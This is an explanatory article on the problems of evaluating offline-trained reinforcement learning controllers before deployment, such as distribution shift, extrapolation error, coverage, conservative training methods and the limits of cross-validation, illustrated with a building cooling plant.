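# Evaluating offline-trained reinforcement learning policies before deployment

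## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what must be known before a policy is deployed?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a system, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes what the system does next. Training adjusts the program to maximize its total reward. In the classic form, the program learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the training algorithm must instead derive a decision rule solely from a fixed record of decisions that a person or another program made in the past, and of what followed.

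Hospitals, vehicle fleets and factories hold years of records of past decisions, but they cannot risk letting an untrained policy learn by trial and error in the real system. These conditions make offline reinforcement learning attractive, but they also create its main practical problem. Someone must decide whether to deploy the new policy before it has made any decisions in the real system, using only evidence about the decisions of its predecessor.

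### A controller for a building's cooling

Suppose an operator has run a large building's cooling plant for a year. Every five minutes, a computer has recorded the sensor readings, the settings the operator chose and the energy the plant used. The owner wants to use this log to build an automatic controller that reduces energy use and keeps the rooms comfortable.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a real project close to the example, which DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane carried out at a university campus and a mixed commercial building. A hand-written program of rules, rather than a person, made the past decisions there, but the definitions still apply, so the project's numbers can fill in the example.

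The *state* $s$ is what the controller observes at one moment. In that project, it consists of 50 readings such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. The *action* $a$ is what the controller sets, here 12 values that include target temperatures and on/off switches. The *reward* $r$ is a score for one step, here minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. An *episode* is a run of consecutive steps with a start and an end. Some episodes, such as a course of treatment, have a natural end, but a building runs continuously, so the analyst divides its log into episodes, say days of 288 steps. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the data, here the operator's habits, and the *target policy* is the one to be evaluated, here the new controller.

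The reward defines what counts as good performance, and someone has to choose it. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for server-room air coolers. Their reward subtracts penalties for fan speed (cubed, because fan power grows with the cube of speed), open water valves, and temperatures near or above a safety threshold. Luo and colleagues left comfort and safety out of the reward and instead imposed 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings, partly because they found it very hard to elicit a specific penalty for each violation. With such a reward, a controller can score very well on energy and still leave the tenants too warm, unless someone checks the constraints separately.

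The rewards of an episode add up to the *return*, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps that use 40, 30 and 30 kWh give a return of $-(40 + 27 + 24.3) = -91.3$. The sum matters because actions differ in how long their effects last. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the order in which the chillers start could change only every few weeks.

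The *value* of a policy is its expected return when it runs in the real system, averaged over weather, occupancy and any randomness in the policy itself. This is the number a prospective user would most like to know. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would choose a different action, and following $\pi$ afterwards. Averaging $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ would pick gives $V^\pi(s)$, and averaging $V^\pi$ over the starting states gives the value of the policy.

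Q-values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, and the *Bellman equation* states how. For a fixed policy it reads, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next action, averaged over the possible next states $s'$ and the actions $a'$ that the policy would take there. The system's dynamics $T$ determine the probability of each next state. Suppose a setting uses 40 kWh in the next five minutes, for a reward of −40. The sky is then equally likely to be clear or cloudy, and the Q-value of the policy's next action is −3,400 if it is clear and −3,000 if it is cloudy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Q-value of the setting is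 $-40 - 0.99 \times 3{,}200 = -3{,}208$.

The equation also gives a way to compute $Q^\pi$. We start from any guess, compute the right-hand side for every state and action, replace the guess with the results, and repeat. The guesses converge to the true Q-function, which is the equation's only solution. This is difficult offline because a log contains samples of what came next only for the state-action pairs that occurred in it, while $a'$ on the right-hand side is the new policy's choice, which the operator may never have made.

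All of this is based on the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice whose usual reference is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The model assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Real sensors rarely capture all of this, and Luo and colleagues say in a footnote that theirs may not have. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning), Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore gave their controllers past observations as well as the latest one.

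### What the log leaves out

The dataset consists of rows $(s, a, r, s')$. One row might hold the readings at 14:05 on a July afternoon, a chilled-water target of 42°F, the energy used until 14:10, and the readings at 14:10. The row does not record what would have happened at 44°F. An analyst can look for another afternoon with similar readings and a 44°F target, but the dataset will not contain one if the operator always chose 42°F in such weather.

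Each row in a decision log scores only the action that was taken, whereas a labelled photograph of a cat lets an engineer mark any guess as right or wrong. This gap is different from the noise and missing entries that every dataset has. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions because a policy must depart from the recorded behaviour somewhere to beat it, and the log contains no outcome for that departure.

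The severity of the gap depends on how varied the past decisions were, and good industrial controllers vary their decisions little. The rule program in Luo and colleagues' buildings was fully deterministic, and many of its actions stayed the same throughout the dataset, which covered less than a year. Zhan and colleagues also found that their data centre's logs had narrow coverage because conventional controllers had produced them. Coverage is the degree to which a dataset contains the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

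The same gap makes evaluation methods hard to test. Checking an estimate of a policy's value requires the true value, and *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out that ordinary logs cannot provide it. Researchers commonly use synthetic or semi-synthetic benchmarks instead, where they know every outcome because they built the system that generates it.

### Online learning, offline learning and imitation

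In online reinforcement learning, the policy being trained collects its own data. If the learned Q-function rates a setting too highly, the controller tries it, the energy meter records the result, and the next update lowers the estimate. Many algorithms are called "off-policy" because they also reuse data from older policies, but most still collect new data as they train. Offline learning collects no new data, so it can't correct overestimates this way.

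Few building owners would let an agent train online in their building for as long as it needs. According to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), which proposes a more data-efficient method, a standard agent must interact with a building for years, and agents that also learn a model of the building still need 6 to 12 months. Wang and colleagues add that exploration may harm the occupants, that building a simulator for each new facility takes expert work, and that the logs of existing controllers otherwise go unused.

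These definitions don't always fit practice. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, including data their own controller was generating, so "offline" best describes the start of their project. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is becoming normal, since many systems now keep adapting after release, and that offline training should aim for policies that improve well from later experience. If they are right, evaluators also need to predict how well a policy will improve after deployment. But the offline-trained policy still runs on the first day, so someone still has to approve it before then.

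*Behaviour cloning* uses the same log to imitate the operator. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the recorded action as the correct answer, for instance by maximising $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i|s_i)$ over the rows. It needs no rewards, but the resulting controller copies the operator's habits, including wasteful ones. Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to work out which habits to drop, so it has to guess the effects of actions that are rare or absent in the log.

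### What ordinary validation takes for granted

Supervised learning has a simple and very successful way to check a model before release. Suppose an engineer trains a model to forecast tomorrow's cooling load. She sets aside some of the days, trains on the others, and computes the average loss on the days she set aside:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If the held-out days are independent draws, this average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on future days, and its standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Cross-validation and early stopping are refinements of the same idea. It works under three conditions, which people seldom spell out because forecasting and classification so often meet them:

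- The held-out sample comes from the same distribution as the cases the model will face in use.
- The loss is the quantity of interest. The engineer wants small forecast errors, and forecast errors are what she measures.
- The model does not change its own inputs. Tomorrow's weather is the same whatever the forecast was.

A deployed policy breaks all three. It takes different actions from the operator's, which bring the building into different states (distributional shift). The training loss measures how well a network fits recorded outcomes or actions, while the owner cares about the return. And the readings at 14:10 depend on what the controller did at 14:05.

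Luo and colleagues ran into the second of these failures. Their network predicted energy use from the state and the action, and its prediction loss was good. But when they varied the action in the input, the prediction often did not change. The recorded actions hardly varied, so the network could fit the data from the state alone, and it was useless for choosing between actions. The team had to build a separate set of tests. In one, they shifted a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the change in predicted energy use with what cooling engineers would expect.

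### Three questions for an evaluator

"Is the policy any good?" can mean several things, and they call for evidence of different strength.

An owner deciding whether a new controller will pay for its installation needs to know how good its policy is, in real units such as kWh per day. Off-policy evaluation estimates this value for a target policy "using only pre-collected historical data generated by another policy", as defined in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019).

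**Which of these policies is best?** Training usually produces several candidate policies, from different settings, random seeds and stopping points. To choose the best one, we only need to rank them correctly. Suppose three controllers would truly use 100, 105 and 110 units of energy. With estimates of 80, 85 and 90, we would still choose the right controller even though each estimate is about 20% too low, whereas with estimates of 104, 103 and 110, we would choose the wrong one even though each is within 4% of the truth. Comparing policies in real trials is slow. Luo and colleagues reported no comparison of model variants because each would have had to run long enough to meet a range of weather and load. Zhan and colleagues compared their method with competing ones on a purpose-built testbed of 22 servers and one cooling unit, because safety violations are unacceptable in production data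 centres.

Anyone replacing a working system must know whether the new policy is at least as good as the one in use. In Luo and colleagues' project, the facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. The average recorded return directly estimates the value of the behaviour policy, which produced the log, but it describes current performance only if that policy is still in use and the plant has not changed. Chillers can foul and sensors can drift. In this project the engineers also tuned the old rules before the live test, so records from before the tuning would have described a weaker baseline. For the new policy's value, a lower bound that holds with high confidence matters more than a best guess.

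Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The best of twenty candidates may still be worse than the operator. A policy can be safely better than the operator even if nobody knows by how much, and that would be enough for many owners.

Evaluating a policy takes time even on the real system. Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each site. They alternated it daily with the old rules, discarded the two hours of data after each switch, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and load. The savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the result but reasonably cautions that two field experiments are not a broad and lasting rollout.

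### When the first trial is on a patient, a vehicle or a plant

A researcher who overrates a policy for a video game loses an afternoon of computing. The score shows that the policy plays badly, and the next version starts from the same saved position. Outside games and simulators, the same mistake can cause harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) lists overheating and server shutdowns as possible results of trial and error in a data centre. Levine and colleagues consider a partly trained policy out of the question in medicine, and even a fully trained one a difficult prospect for clinicians. They also list driving among the dangerous cases.

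In these settings, approving a bad policy can be much worse than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good cooling controller costs the owner perhaps a tenth of the plant's energy bill until someone tries again. Approving a bad treatment policy harms people, and correcting the policy later does not undo that harm. Bad policies can also take a while to detect. A building produces about 300 five-minute records a day, and a controller that works in mild weather may fail in the first hot week.

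Caution also has a downside, and in the building industry it has held back the use of reinforcement learning. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building. Wang and Hong attribute this to the time and data that training requires, doubts about security and robustness, and controllers that generalise poorly from one building to another.

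## Why does a policy that looks good on the data fail when it runs?

A controller can look good on the log because it chooses nearly the same settings as the operator did, or because the Q-function from its training predicts a high return. It can still run badly for three reasons. Its own actions can lead the building into states that the log barely contains, training tends to pick out actions whose value it has overestimated, and the building may have changed since the log ended. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

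### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning shows the problem most simply, since a cloned policy only has to copy the actions in the data. Suppose it picks the wrong setting in 1% of the states on held-out days. If errors occur independently at each step, the policy has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of getting through 100 steps without one, and less than a 6% chance of getting through a full day of 288 steps.

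The engineer measured the 1% error rate on states that the operator's decisions had produced. A wrong setting can move the building into a state the operator never allowed. The log has no example there for the policy to copy, so the error rate may be far above 1%, and one error can make further errors more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound on the loss grows with the square of the length of the run. The argument is short. Let a run last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy errs at step $t$ in the states the expert would reach, and $\varepsilon$ the average of these probabilities. Until its first error, the copy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, and the chance that the first error comes at step $t$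 is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that we assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most $T$. Summing over the steps gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T = J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the expert. In ordinary forecasting, where a mistake does not affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes is only $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$ the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most any policy could incur, so it promises nothing. A direct calculation says more. If the copy never recovers from its first error, it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average, while the held-out test suggests one.

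In real systems, errors often grow more slowly than quadratically. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that some problems do reach quadratic growth, but it also proves a milder bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For most cooling decisions $u$ is small, because the effects of five minutes at the wrong water temperature soon wear off, but it is large for a car drifting off the road.

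The $\varepsilon$ in the milder bound is the error rate in the states that the new policy itself reaches, so measuring it requires running the policy. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, runs the policy, asks the expert what she would have done in the states it reached, and adds her answers to the training data. This is impossible with only a fixed log. Even when an algorithm can run the policy and query the expert, it cannot beat the quadratic growth in the worst case without additional assumptions, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

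Offline reinforcement learning is meant to produce a policy that acts differently from the operator, so the policy is more likely to reach unfamiliar states than one trained to copy the operator. Training does not reveal this problem. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training updates never evaluate the Q-function at an unrecorded state. The policy may first encounter such states when it runs.

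### Why the search for high values finds overestimates

The training updates do evaluate unrecorded *actions*, and this causes a different failure. Suppose that in some state the log contains many examples of one action, worth 1.0, and none of twenty others, each worth 0. The Q-network still estimates a value for each of the twenty by extrapolating from other states and actions. Suppose the errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7. Each estimate is then unbiased, but the largest of twenty normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate among the twenty worthless actions is expected to be about 1.3.

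The chance that at least one unrecorded action has an estimate above the good action's 1.0 is about 80%. A policy that picks the highest estimate therefore earns nothing four times out of five, even though its estimated value is then higher than that of a policy that sticks to the recorded action. The error grows with the number of actions. With 200 unrecorded actions, the highest estimate would be about 1.9, and a cooling controller that sets twelve values at once has far more than 200 combinations to choose from.

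The error does not stay where it arose. Q-learning, the classic method for finding a good policy, trains $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The maximum selects the overestimated action at the next step and passes its inflated value back to the current one, even if the log covers the current action well. If each update adds an overestimate $b$ to whatever error the next step already carries, the error $e$ follows

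$$e_{k+1} = b + \gamma e_k, \qquad e_k \to b\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can reach 30. A constant $b$ is a simplification, since real errors vary from state to state and some cancel. With a neural network, the error can also exceed 30, because raising one estimate shifts others, including those used to compute the next targets.

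The first clear demonstration came from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, who called the problem extrapolation error. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy network towards actions with high Q-values, to control a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. It learned from three kinds of fixed data:

- everything that another DDPG agent had recorded over a million steps of training, with heavy random noise on its actions for variety
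- the growing record of a second agent that was training at the same time, with the same algorithm and exactly the same data
- a million steps from an already trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second comparison is the most informative because the two agents differed only in which one was acting. The offline agent still did much worse in every trial, while the acting agent's value estimates stayed stable. When trained on expert data, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its Q-function rated too highly, and failed to learn.

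Fujimoto and colleagues identified two other sources of error besides missing actions. When a log has few examples of an action, the outcomes it records don't accurately reflect what tends to follow that action. Even with enough data, training minimises the average error over the log, so the fit can be poor at actions that the log rarely contains but the new policy often takes.

Continuous actions make it easier for a policy to find actions whose values are overestimated, but the problem also occurs with discrete actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, where a player has only a few moves, and they also did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The algorithms with stable value estimates performed best. A high estimated value is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good, and in at least one later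 study the worst policies had the highest estimates.

### Coverage, defined

Compounding errors and overestimated actions both do their damage where the log is thin. The formal definition of coverage measures how thin it is for a particular policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

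Let $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the share of the same pair in the distribution that produced the log. The log covers the policy if the ratio of the two has a finite upper bound:

$$C = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)} < \infty$$

$C$ is usually called the concentrability coefficient. For continuous readings, probability densities replace the shares. The ratio is one-sided, so situations in the log that the new policy would never enter do no harm, however many there are.

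A year of five-minute records has about 105,000 rows. Suppose the new controller would spend 10% of its time running hot afternoons at 44°F, but the operator did this in only 0.1% of the rows, about 105 of them. Then $C$ is at least 100. If the operator never did it, $C$ is infinite. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that a large $C$ raises the amount of data needed, however simple the system is, and that if $C$ is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

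The probabilities of rare choices also multiply over a run. If the operator picked 44°F one time in ten, and some state arises only after three such choices in a row, the operator reached that state about a thousandth as often as a controller that always picks 44°F would.

An evaluator cannot compute $C$ directly from the log because the numerator depends on which states the new policy would visit, and nobody has observed that. She can check whether the operator ever took the new policy's preferred action in a recorded state, but that covers only the actions in the ratio, not the states. Good coverage also does not protect against hidden confounding, where past decisions depended on something the log does not record.

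### When the system has changed since the log ended

A policy can fail even when the log has perfect coverage, because the system may change after the data is collected. Ni and colleagues distinguish this problem from poor coverage and note that the dynamics, rewards or task may shift so that an action that was best in the log is no longer best.

Reanalyzing the old data cannot reveal such a shift. If two buildings have identical logs and a contractor then replaces a chiller in one of them, any calculation on those logs still gives the same estimate of the new controller's performance for both buildings. If the controller now performs differently in the two, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. More data from before the replacement would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

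An evaluator can correct for some changes once they are known. If the electricity tariff changes, for example, the evaluator can recompute the reward in every row from the recorded energy use. Comparing early and late months may reveal changes within the logged period and give some idea of how quickly the plant drifts. To learn about changes after the last row, the evaluator needs new measurements or information from whoever maintains the equipment. Daily retraining, as in the cooling project of Luo and colleagues, picks up these changes only as new data arrive.

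### How conservative training works

Most offline algorithms since 2018 are designed to keep the policy search from favoring actions whose Q-values are overestimated. They either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the Q-values of other actions.

Adding a behaviour-cloning penalty is the simplest way. An algorithm called TD3+BC trains a policy network to maximise

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s,\pi(s))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big]$$

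where $\bar Q$ is the estimated value after rescaling, $a$ is the recorded action, and the squared distance is an average over the components of the action. An unrecorded action now has to look better by enough to pay for its distance from the operator's choice. A small weight $w$ gives something close to pure imitation, and a large one removes the protection.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, leaves the policy alone and changes the Q-function. With $\pi_\beta$ for the behaviour policy, each update solves

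$$\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

with states taken from the log. The last term is the ordinary fit to the Bellman target. The first pushes down the Q-values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions that the operator took. If a table holds a separate Q-value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

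$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose the new policy picks two settings equally often, and the operator used them 5% and 95% of the time. The rare setting's Q-value falls by $9\alpha$ and the common one's rises by about $0.47\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the average Q-value under the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on the policy's true value. The tabular proof assumes that the operator had some chance of taking every action. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate, but it depends on constants of the system that a practitioner rarely knows.

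*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids asking about unrecorded actions altogether. It needs an estimate of the best value available in a state, and it obtains one from the recorded actions alone by fitting $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

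At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the average. At $\tau = 0.9$, a Q-value above $V(s)$ counts nine times as much as one equally far below. If the operator took two actions equally often, with Q-values of 0 and 1, $V(s)$ equals $\tau$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The algorithm then trains the Q-function on $r + \gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over untested actions. Finally, it extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of behaviour cloning that gives a recorded action more weight the further its Q-value exceeds $V(s)$.

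All of these methods are designed to reduce the overestimation of untested actions, and they often work well. They help much less with unfamiliar states, because their penalties apply at the states in the log. They don't help at all when a chiller has been replaced.

### Choosing how conservative to be

Each method has a setting for how much weight to give the data relative to the Q-function, and results can depend heavily on it. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, ran TD3+BC with many values of this setting, $w$, where a higher $w$ gives the Q-function more weight. They used nine tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The mean score was 66.6 for $w$ up to 3, 41.9 between 3 and 20, and 19.3 between 20 and 80. They placed the first boundary at the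 algorithm's best score, which increases the contrast somewhat, but the drop is still clear. Too much caution did less harm here, as the policy still scored 62.6 at $w = 0.2$.

The quality of the logged decisions determines whether a practitioner should respond to that asymmetry by erring on the side of imitation. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a bias towards the data makes offline methods struggle where the recorded decisions were poor. Yet people often use these methods to improve on poor decisions. Ni and colleagues add that if training drives an action's probability to almost zero, later experience may never show that the action was good.

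IQL has a similar problem. Raising $\tau$ brings $V(s)$ closer to the value of the best recorded action, but setting it too high cut the total return by 16.2% in the tests reported in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023).

The penalty strength that keeps a policy closest to the data may not give the best performance. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of CQL's $\alpha$ on a simulated task in which a robot arm handles two cubes. They marked out the region containing 95% of a cloned policy's actions and counted how often the trained policy went outside it. This happened least at $\alpha = 2$, but success at the task peaked at $\alpha = 10$ and then fell. They suggest that an excessive penalty lowers all Q-values together, until the values for good and bad actions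 barely differ. The team could find the best $\alpha$ only because they could run every version in a simulator.

### Where offline methods fail now

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that the method for extracting a policy from a Q-function often mattered more than the method for learning the Q-function. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards and poor data, where learning the values was the hard part. For years, most researchers had blamed poor offline results on inaccurate Q-functions. To test this, the study trained Q-functions by several methods, extracted policies from each in different ways, and varied the amount of data for the two steps independently, across 15,488 runs in eight simulated environments.

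A method that moves the policy directly towards higher Q-values under a cloning penalty, much as TD3+BC does, did at least as well as the widely used AWR in 15 of 16 comparisons. On one walking task it scored 191 to AWR's 99, with the same kind of Q-function. AWR can only reweight recorded actions, so it cannot move past them even where the Q-function correctly rates actions further out more highly. A few examples with very large weights can also dominate its training. Park and colleagues, who tuned the penalty separately for each setting, advise against using AWR at all. That seems too strong for someone who has no simulator to tune in, because a penalty that is too weak lets the policy move too far from the recorded actions.

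Lin and colleagues go further and train the policy only to imitate the data, without using Q-values. At run time it proposes several actions, and the Q-function picks the one it rates highest. With IQL's Q-function, average success over 30 simulated tasks rose from 48% to 68%. The number of proposals still trades value against support from the data, although they present the method as a way out of that trade-off. On the two-cube task, success was 5% with one proposal, 77% with four and 62% with 32. As in the example of the twenty actions, a longer list of candidates is more likely to include one that the Q-function badly overrates. Training the policy separately from the Q-function also accounts for less of the gain than these averages suggest. On a puzzle task, letting the original IQL policy propose several actions raised its success from 32% to as much as 72%, compared with 78% for the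 imitating policy.

Choi and colleagues' results also complicate the case for extraction. They replaced TD3+BC's single policy with a chain of four, each anchored to the one before, and in the middle range of strengths the mean score rose from 41.9 to 79.9. But the first policy in the chain already scored roughly 71, only about 9 points below the last. So about three quarters of the gain came from a policy that stayed closer to the data and gave the Q-function less extreme targets. Better extraction helps, but this is also evidence that keeping the value estimates stable matters a great deal.

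Park and colleagues also took policies trained offline with IQL on six tasks, let them continue to learn online, and tracked how far their actions were from an expert policy's. In many of the tasks, performance improved while this distance stayed flat on training and validation states and fell only on the states the policy itself visited. Current methods may therefore already do about as well as they can on the states in the log, and fail mostly on unfamiliar states outside it. A validation set drawn from the same log contains no examples of those states.

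If they are right, a more varied log should help more than a more expert one. They tested this on two tasks, using data from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. Performance generally improved with noisier data, even though the recorded decisions were worse. An owner with a year of logging still ahead could therefore ask the operator to vary the settings within safe limits.

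## Why does cross-validation not show how well a policy will perform?

An engineer can train the controller on ten months of the building's records and compute its loss on the other two. This will expose a network that has merely memorised its training rows, but it won't show how much energy the controller will use, because the records from all twelve months are of the operator's decisions, not the controller's.

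### What a held-out loss measures

Suppose she scores each controller by the squared distance between its settings and the recorded ones. As the held-out set grows, the average approaches the first of these quantities, while the owner cares about the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mathcal D}}\big[\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\big] \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

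A cross-validation score averages over situations in the log and contains no rewards, while a policy's performance is the average reward over the situations that the new policy would bring about.

Suppose two controllers each differ from the operator's chilled-water target by 2°F on 300 of 1,000 held-out rows. One raises the target on mild days, when the rooms need less cooling, and saves energy, while the other lowers it and wastes energy. Both have a loss of $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. A perfect copy of the operator has a loss of zero but saves no energy. Cross-validation rotates which rows are held out, but the same operator chose the targets in all of them, so it only estimates this loss more precisely.

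Methods that learn a Q-function have a second kind of loss, which measures how closely the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out rows. Unlike the first, this loss uses the rewards, but the obvious way to compute it can favour a wrong Q-function over the right one.

### Why the squared TD error can prefer wrong values

For a row $(s,a,r,s')$, the temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with the one recorded next state in place of the average over all possible ones:

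$$\delta = Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

If the policy is random, the last term is an average over its actions. The mean of $\delta$ over the possible next states is the Bellman residual, which is zero everywhere for the true Q-function. But the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so, as van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, point out, squaring the TD error adds an unwanted term:

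$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 \mid s,a\big] = \big(\text{Bellman residual}\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s')) \mid s,a\big)$$

The variance depends on the candidate Q-function. A candidate that gives similar values to all the possible next states has a low variance, even if the true values of those states differ a lot. If the next state is certain, the only variance left comes from noise in the reward, which is the same for every candidate, so the comparison is fair.

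A tiny example shows how much damage the extra term can do. An episode begins in a start state, where the reward is 0. It moves with equal chance to state A, which gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, or to state B, which gives −1 and ends it. There are no choices to make, and $\gamma = 1$. The true values of the start state, A and B are 0, +1 and −1. Compare them with the wrong values 0, +½ and −½:

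| Per episode | True values (0, +1, −1) | Wrong values (0, +½, −½) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error at the start | 1 | ¼ |
| Squared TD error at A or B | 0 | ¼ |
| **Total squared TD error** | **1** | **½** |
| of which squared Bellman residual | 0 | ¼ |
| of which variance | 1 | ¼ |

The wrong values have half the total squared TD error of the true ones, and no other values have a lower total. For values of the form $(0, c, -c)$, the total is $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, which is lowest at $c = ½$, so minimizing the squared TD error would select the wrong values.

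A larger held-out set does not help, because every episode adds 1 to the total for the true values and ½ to the total for the wrong ones, whichever branch it takes.

The wrong values get the start state right, but a controller that relied on them could still choose badly. Given a choice between moving to A and a guaranteed reward of 0.7, it would take the 0.7 and earn 0.3 less than it would by moving to A.

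The earlier cooling plant example has the same problem. The Q-value of the policy's next action was −3,400 under a clear sky and −3,000 under a cloudy one. Those values were correct, yet they produce a squared TD error of about 39,000 at that step. A Q-function that ignored the sky and used −3,200 in both cases would have zero error at that step, although its mistake would add error at later steps.

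### Why one next state is not enough

If we could return to the start state and draw a second next state independently of the first, we could multiply the two TD errors together instead of squaring one. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so this would give the squared Bellman residual without the variance.

In the example, the true values give TD errors of +1 or −1 at the start state. The product of the errors from two independent draws is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages 0. The wrong values also average 0 there, but A and B still add ¼ to their total, so the true values now rank first with a total of 0.

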